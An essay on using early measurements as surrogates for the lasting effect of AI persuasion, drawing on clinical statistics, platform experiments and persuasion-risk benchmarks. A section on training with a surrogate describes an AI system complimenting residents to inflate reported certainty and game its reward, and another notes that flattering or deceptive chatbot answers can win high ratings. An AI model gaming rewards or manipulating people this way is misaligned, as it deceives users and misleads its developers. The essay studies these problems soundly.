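Some of the necessary data may already exist. In the first British experiment, Hackenburg and colleagues randomly assigned the persuasive conversations to eight sets of instructions, including information, storytelling and deep canvassing. A month later, they resurveyed people who had talked with GPT-4o. Comparing the results for each set of instructions at both times would show whether those that worked best immediately also worked best a month later. The comparison would be noisy, because each set was used in only an eighth of the conversations.

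A more direct test would compare a trained system with an untrained one and survey everybody again after a month. About 0.9 points of the reward model's 2.32-point gain should remain if every conversation keeps 40 percent of its effect, and about 0.5 points if the slope is 0.2. Distinguishing even 0.9 points from zero would take about 17,000 people per group, by the calculation used earlier for delayed rewards.

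A larger contrast could be studied with far fewer participants. Hackenburg and colleagues used their results to predict which combinations of model, instructions, personal information and training would persuade people most. The 500 conversations with the highest predictions had an immediate effect of 15.9 points, compared with 9.4 for the average conversation. If 40 percent of that difference lasted, 2.6 points would remain after a month. A study would need to recruit about 2,200 people per group to have an 80 percent chance of detecting this, assuming a standard deviation of 25 points and that a third of participants did not return.

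Such an experiment couldn't show which component made the effect last or fade. But a difference near 2.6 points after a month would support the use of immediate rewards, and one near 1.3 would mean they work about half as well as expected. If the optimized conversations had a smaller effect than the average ones after a month, training on immediate change would be making persuasion worse by the measure that matters to a campaign.

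## Whether an early measurement can stand in for a late one

A developer who can't wait a month for each result, and doesn't trust a rating taken on the day, can look for a better early measurement. Medical researchers have long had the same problem. A cancer trial that counts deaths may take years, whereas a scan can show much sooner whether a tumour has shrunk. But a drug can shrink tumours without helping patients live longer, so statisticians have tried to define when an early measurement can serve as a surrogate for a later one.

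### Prentice's criterion

A correlation between the early measurement and the final outcome is not enough for Prentice (1989), in *Surrogate Endpoints in Clinical Trials*. He wants researchers to be able to find out whether treatments differ in the outcome by testing whether they differ in the surrogate. Let *Z* be the treatment, *S* the surrogate and *Y* the outcome. His criterion is then, in simplified form,

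P(*Y* | *S*, *Z*) = P(*Y* | *S*).

A surrogate must help predict the outcome, and once we know a person's surrogate value, also knowing which treatment they received must not improve the prediction.

One of Prentice's examples, a trial of breast cancer screening, shows how demanding this is. To use diagnoses of advanced cancer in place of deaths, researchers must define "advanced" broadly enough that the cancers left out rarely kill anyone, but narrowly enough that women with the diagnosis face the same risk of death whether or not they had been screened. A definition that meets one requirement may well fail the other.

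A surrogate is also valid only for particular treatments. Blood pressure may predict how well different blood pressure drugs prevent heart disease, but it is unlikely to do so for drugs that lower cholesterol.

In the town, the obvious surrogate for support next month is support right after the conversation. Two residents might both rate the plan at 61 that day. One started at 50 and moved during the conversation, while the other talked about something else and has rated the plan at about 61 for years. Prentice's criterion requires the same expected rating from both a month later. Most follow-up studies suggest that the persuaded resident is more likely to slip back, in which case the criterion fails.

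### When a better surrogate means a worse outcome

A treatment can improve the surrogate and worsen the outcome, even though people with a better surrogate have better outcomes. Suppose 100 residents have a pushy conversation about the plan and 100 don't:

| | Supporters today | Of these, supporters next month | Opponents today | Of these, supporters next month | All supporters next month |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
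| Without the conversation | 50 | 45 | 50 | 5 | 50 |
| With the conversation | 60 | 42 | 40 | 2 | 44 |

The conversation adds 10 supporters today. In both groups, today's supporters are far more likely than today's opponents to support the plan next month. Yet the conversation reduces the number of supporters next month by six, perhaps because some residents come to resent the pressure. Chen, Geng and Jia (2007), in *Criteria for surrogate end points*, call this a *surrogate paradox*.

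The surrogate in this example fails Prentice's criterion, because 90 percent of today's supporters stay loyal without the conversation and only 70 percent with it. But Chen, Geng and Jia show that the paradox can occur even when a surrogate meets the criteria that statisticians had proposed by then. Suppose next month's rating depends only on today's, so that residents at 40 today will be at 30, those at 50 will stay there and those at 80 will be at 65. Without a conversation, everyone is at 50. The conversation moves half of the residents up to 80 and annoys the other half, who drop to 40. A developer who looked only at today's average would see it rise by 10 points, to 60, but next month it will be 47.5, lower than the 50 it would have been without the conversation.

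### Combining several early measurements

One measurement rarely captures everything a treatment does, so economists often combine several. The *surrogate index* (Athey, Chetty and colleagues, 2025) predicts the late outcome from a set of early measurements. It requires two datasets. The first comes from an experiment and includes who received the treatment and their early measurements, but not the late outcome. The second includes both the early measurements and the late outcome, but need not include any information about treatment.

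Researchers use the second set to fit a model that predicts the late outcome from the early measurements and people's background. They apply the model to everyone in the experiment, then compare the average prediction for the treated and control groups. In the simplest linear case,

forecast effect = *g*₁ × (effect on measure 1) + *g*₂ × (effect on measure 2) + …,

where each *g* is the weight of that measure in the prediction.

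The forecast is correct under three assumptions:

- *Unconfoundedness*: nothing else explains the difference between treated and control participants. Random assignment ensures this.
- *Surrogacy*: the early measurements, together with people's background, satisfy Prentice's criterion.
- *Comparability*: the early measurements predict the late outcome in the same way in both sets of data.

Researchers can't test these assumptions without further data. Athey and colleagues had such data from a Californian programme in the 1980s that helped people on welfare find work. They set aside the long-term results from Riverside, one of the programme's locations, and forecast them with a model fitted to data on 13,725 people in three other locations. Over nine years, the programme raised employment in Riverside by an average of 6.4 percentage points. The average effect over the first six quarters was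 much larger, at 11.7 points, because the effect faded over time. The index based on those six quarters gave an estimate of 6.1 points for the nine-year average.

The nine-year average was easier to predict because it includes the six quarters used to make the forecast. For the remaining 30 quarters, I calculate that the effect was about 5.3 points and that the index implied about 5.0, so the forecast was still close, even though a direct test rejected comparability. With only one quarter of data, however, the index gave an estimate of 1.1 points.

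The method has done less well in other tests. *Estimating long-term treatment effects without long-term outcome data* (Bernard, Lee and Wang, 2023) tried it on nine long experiments in developing countries. The method underestimated positive effects by an average of 0.05 standard deviations, though its standard errors were about half the size of those from the real long-term results. Predicting individual outcomes more accurately did not make the forecasts less biased.

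Unmeasured causes can also make the forecast too large. *Nonparametric Jackknife Instrumental Variable Estimation and Confounding Robust Surrogate Indices* (2024) explains that this can happen even if a treatment's whole effect passes through the early measurements. If party loyalty raises support for a policy both today and next month, the two ratings will correlate more strongly than they would from persuasion alone. *The Proximal Surrogate Index* (2026) proposes a method for dealing with such unmeasured causes.

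### Why ordinary opinions are poor training data

The Riverside forecast probably worked because people who find a job with help tend to lose it in much the same way as people who find one on their own. This may not hold for opinions, because most differences between people's ratings of a policy are old and stable, whereas a difference that a chatbot has just created may be gone in a week.

A model fitted to the invented people whose attitudes never change and whose answers contain a little noise would predict next month's rating very accurately. It would give today's rating a weight of 1 ÷ 1.1, or 0.91. If a conversation then raised ratings by 10 points, the model would forecast a lasting effect of 9.1 points. Adding the rating from before the conversation to the model would cut the weight on today's rating to 0.48 and the forecast to 4.8 points. Either forecast would be the same whether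 the real effect vanished overnight or lasted for life, because nobody in the data used to fit the model had been persuaded of anything.

Developers therefore need data from earlier persuasion experiments that included follow-ups. The simplest way to use them is to multiply a new message's immediate effect by the share of their initial effect that similar messages retained. *Evaluating for the Long Term* (Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues, 2026) calls a short-run effect used this way, with or without a conversion factor, an *autosurrogate*. The paper came out of a workshop where 26 experts from 15 online platforms and four universities agreed that more elaborate forecasts often fail to beat autosurrogates.

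### What online platforms have found

Online platforms have far more experiments to learn from. In *Evaluating the Surrogate Index as a Decision-Making Tool*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2023) looked back at 200 tests of Netflix's recommendation algorithms, which together compared 1,098 variants with controls. They used the first 14 days of each test to forecast the average result over 63 days. The forecast and the full result led to the same statistical conclusion about 95 percent of the time.

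That number is less impressive than it looks, because about 79 percent of the full results weren't statistically significant, and a forecaster who always predicted "no significant effect" would have been right that often. Of the variants that Netflix would have launched based on the early forecast, 79 percent also passed after 63 days. Those launches would have included 65 percent of all the variants that passed after 63 days, and none that did significant harm.

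Zhang, Zhao and colleagues conclude that the shorter tests are probably worth the errors. A company that finds 65 percent of its good ideas needs about 53 percent more tests to make the same gains, and shortening tests from two months to two weeks could let it run up to 300 percent more.

A persuasion researcher can't count on the same success. In the Netflix tests, the first 14 days make up 22 percent of the 63-day average. Users also kept receiving the new recommendations throughout, much as people keep seeing ads during a two-month campaign. A single conversation ends on the first day, so later measurements capture only what remains of its effect.

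The experts whom Sigerson and colleagues consulted also thought that effects rarely switch between positive and negative. But they listed exceptions, often involving the quality of content. Facebook gave a random group of users a feed with fewer of its quality filters, including those against clickbait. These users were more active by most measures after a month, but less active after two years. When YouTube demoted videos that it classified as "trashy" or tabloid-style, viewing time was down 0.5 percent after three weeks but up after three months.

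Early and late measurements of persuasion can easily agree on the sign of an effect, because nearly all the messages a developer considers will have a positive effect. The choice between messages therefore depends on which effect is largest.

How a company uses its early data also matters. *Targeting for long-term outcomes* (2020) compared ways of deciding which customers should receive an offer. From the second month on, estimates from a surrogate index were indistinguishable from the offer's actual effect on revenue over 18 months, but choosing customers by their revenue in the first one to six months did not do detectably better than the company's existing practice.

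### Learning from results as they arrive

Spotify wanted to recommend podcasts that people would still be listening to two months later. If it waited 60 days for each result, it would learn nothing about a podcast while it was still new. *Impatient Bandits* (Zhang, Baldwin-McDonald and colleagues, 2025) describes a system designed to solve this problem by updating its forecast of the 60-day result every day.

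The system bases its initial forecasts on older podcasts, for which it has complete 60-day records. If people who return on days 2, 5 and 9 have usually kept listening, those early visits raise the forecast for a new podcast. The system also tracks the uncertainty in its forecasts. To choose a podcast, it draws a random value from each one's current range of forecasts and picks the podcast with the highest value, so podcasts with little data still get a chance.

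The researchers tested this in simulations based on the listening records of real users, with 200 podcasts to choose from. They compared it with three alternatives:

| What the system learned from | Result |
|---|---|
| Whether people returned the day after discovering the podcast | Kept making costly mistakes |
| The complete 60-day result only | About as bad until day 60, then improved |
| Each day's listening as it arrived | Only slightly worse than perfect information |
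| The complete result, known at once (impossible in practice) | Best |

*Impatient Bandits* (2023), an earlier version of the study, found that the next-day measure did well for about a month before its limits became clear. A developer who stopped the test after three weeks would have thought the measure was a good surrogate.

Spotify then ran a two-month test with hundreds of millions of users. The control system used only complete 60-day results and gave new podcasts a standard score. With daily updating instead, each appearance of a recently released podcast led to over 50 percent more days of listening in the following 60 days. Across all podcasts on that part of the screen, the gain was 7 percent. Users discovered slightly fewer podcasts per appearance overall, so the change would have looked worse if judged by discoveries alone.

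In the simulations, the advantage depended on the older records. When Zhang, Baldwin-McDonald and colleagues replaced the expectations learned from those records with uninformative ones, the system did no better than one that waited 60 days. Their full data set contained 8.77 million listening histories. Persuasion researchers have nothing like it, and their data are harder to collect. Spotify records listening automatically, whereas someone has to pay for every extra survey of the town's residents. Each day's listening also counts towards the 60-day total, but a rating in the first week is not part of the rating a month later.

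### A survey after a few days

A survey after a few days is still the most promising surrogate for lasting attitude change, because most of the politeness and temporary emphasis that inflate the immediate rating would have faded by then. For the newspaper opinion articles, the 10-day survey could have replaced the 30-day one.

How early is too early depends on how fast the transient part fades. Take the town's two messages, about children's lungs and about shops in the next town, and suppose the transient part of each effect halves every five days:

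| Day | Children's lungs | Shops in the next town |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.0 | 8.0 |
| 5 | 7.0 | 6.0 |
| 10 | 4.5 | 5.0 |
| 15 | 3.3 | 4.5 |
| 30 | 2.2 | 4.1 |

The shops message takes the lead after about eight days, so a survey on day 5 would show the wrong message ahead. A precise enough survey on day 10 would show the right one ahead, but the gap that day is only half a point, and detecting it would take over 14 times as many people as detecting the gap on day 30. On day 15, it would take a little over twice as many.

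Other early signs might improve the forecast. Someone who feels certain of a new opinion may be slower to give it up, so a developer could ask residents how sure they are. The developer would then have to show that messages which raise certainty more also have longer-lasting effects. Showing that people who are certain change their minds less wouldn't be enough, because many of them were certain before the conversation. Recall of the conversation might also help, but the only test of it, by Lin and colleagues, was too imprecise to be of much use.

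In the donation experiment, the AI had a large early lead over human canvassers but no detectable lead later. This happened even though the experiment measured behaviour, which seems more convincing than a rating because people have to give something up.

To learn which early signs predict lasting effects, researchers need many messages whose effects last for different lengths of time. They can't learn what makes one message outlast another from five opinion articles that all kept about half of their effect. Sigerson and colleagues point out that an index learned purely from experiments needs at least as many long experiments as it has components. Coppock's 18 experiments would meet that minimum for an index with few components, but many of the estimates of how much of the effect remained were very uncertain.

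Pooling experiments can also make persuasion seem to last when none occurred. If 100 experiments tested messages that do nothing, some treated groups would by chance contain more people who already like the policy, and those groups would score higher at both surveys. Large immediate "effects" would therefore go with large later ones. If people's ratings at the two dates have a correlation of 0.8 and vary equally, a regression of the later effects on the immediate ones would make it look as if 80 percent of the effect lasts.

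Sigerson and colleagues describe a remedy called *experiment splitting*. Researchers randomly divide each experiment's participants in half, then calculate the immediate effect from one half and the later effect from the other. Because the chance errors in the two halves are unrelated, they still obscure the relationship between the two effects but no longer create a false one.

### When an optimizer trains on the surrogate

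Suppose the town's developer solves all these problems and finds that, for past messages,

lasting effect = 0.1 × (effect on support) + 0.2 × (effect on certainty).

The usual conversation raises both support and certainty by 10 points on the day, and the formula correctly forecasts a lasting effect of 3. The developer then rewards the AI system with the formula's forecast. This reward leads the system to compliment residents on knowing their own minds, which raises their reported certainty by 30 points instead of 10. The forecast rises to 7, but the residents have learned nothing new about the plan and the lasting effect is still 3.

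The formula was right about the old messages, because people had become certain by hearing good arguments, and so their certainty predicted persistence. The optimizer's messages got people to say they were certain in another way. Athey and colleagues give a similar example from advertising. Clicks may predict purchases as long as advertisements are informative, but clickbait produces clicks from people who don't want the product. One expert in the workshop described a company that finds that activity on day 7 predicts activity on day 60, then sends users a notification every seven days.

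Prentice warned that a surrogate is valid only for particular treatments, which is especially important here because an optimizer produces new treatments in every round of training. Using several early measurements makes the surrogate harder, but not impossible, to exploit. For example, Athey and colleagues suggest measuring time spent on the website as well as clicks.

The developer can also keep checking the forecast against real follow-ups, which takes far fewer people than training on the delayed reward. Detecting that the lasting effect is 3 points rather than 7 takes about 600 answers per group, assuming a standard deviation of 25 points. Smaller errors are harder to detect. The forecast's confidence interval won't reveal them, because it is calculated from the noise in the early measurements, on the assumption that the link to the later outcome is correct.

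### Simulating the future

Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *RLHS*, try to avoid the wait by simulating an answer's consequences. When people rate a chatbot's answer straight away, they have to guess how useful it will be, and a flattering or deceptive answer can win a high rating. In *reinforcement learning from hindsight simulation*, a language model first generates plausible consequences of the conversation, and the evaluator rates the answer in light of them. A shopper might be pleased to hear that a television has a certain feature, but less pleased after a simulated purchase in which the feature turns out to be missing. In a study with human users, a system trained with simulated hindsight helped people reach their goals more often than one trained on immediate ratings.

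The method works best when the consequences follow from facts available to the simulator, such as what the television can do. But nobody can look up how much of a 10-point change in opinion a resident will keep. A language model could play the resident a month later, but its answer would depend on what it had learned about forgetting, rival arguments and the local news. The simulated opinion would be another surrogate, and the optimizer could learn to produce changes that last in the simulation but not in real residents.

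Hindsight simulation also has a different aim, which is to reward answers that people would still be glad of later. That is the better aim for a developer who cares about users, but the reward doesn't measure how long persuasion lasts, because a false claim can change someone's opinion for years without doing them any good.

### What risk evaluations measure

People who assess the risks of persuasive AI must choose when to measure its effects, as must the people who build it. OpenAI's ratings of how persuasive o1's messages seemed don't measure attitude change at any date. Hackenburg and colleagues, several of whom worked at the UK government's AI Security Institute, measured attitude change in their British experiments at two dates for GPT-4o and one for the other models.

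Chen, Kalla and Le (2026), in *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, compared seven models from Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI in two experiments with 19,145 people, measuring attitudes immediately after the conversation. In the first experiment, the AI models raised the share of people who supported lower tuition fees for illegal immigrants by 20.3 percentage points, while a short video of a human advocate raised it by 13.5 points.

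An assessor can forecast how much of that lead would last by applying the five-week retained shares from the earlier immigration experiment, which were 57 percent for the chatbot and 56 percent for the video. This gives lasting effects of about 11.6 points for the chatbot and 7.6 points for the video, a lead of 4 points. If the errors in the two shares are independent, the uncertainty in the shares alone gives this lead a margin of error of about 5 points. The forecast also assumes that shares measured with an older model, a longer video and a different scale still apply.

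The new experiments give a reason to doubt that assumption. When Chen, Kalla and Le gave four models the information instructions that had worked best in Britain, GPT-4.1's effect fell from 17.1 points to 12.7, while the effects of the other three changed little or rose slightly. If the immediate benefit of a strategy varies so much between models, the share of the effect that lasts may vary too.

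The measurement an assessor needs depends on the danger. If a chatbot could sway people minutes before they vote or send money, the immediate effect matters most, and a low score a month later would be falsely reassuring. If the worry is that AI systems might gradually shift public opinion, the delayed effect matters more, and ideally the assessor would measure it after repeated conversations. A forecast from a surrogate estimates what would remain if the new system's effects faded like those of earlier systems. It is most useful when a model is about to be released and there is no time for a follow-up, but that is also when the model is most likely to differ from its predecessors.

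The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes an "evidence dilemma" for governments, which may adopt ineffective measures if they act too early and leave people exposed if they wait for conclusive data. Assessors can ease this dilemma for persuasion. When a model comes out, they could publish the immediate effect and a forecast of the later effect, state what share they assumed would last, and then survey a random subset of the participants again a month later. The follow-up would come too late to inform that model's release, but it would test the forecast and improve the one for the next model.
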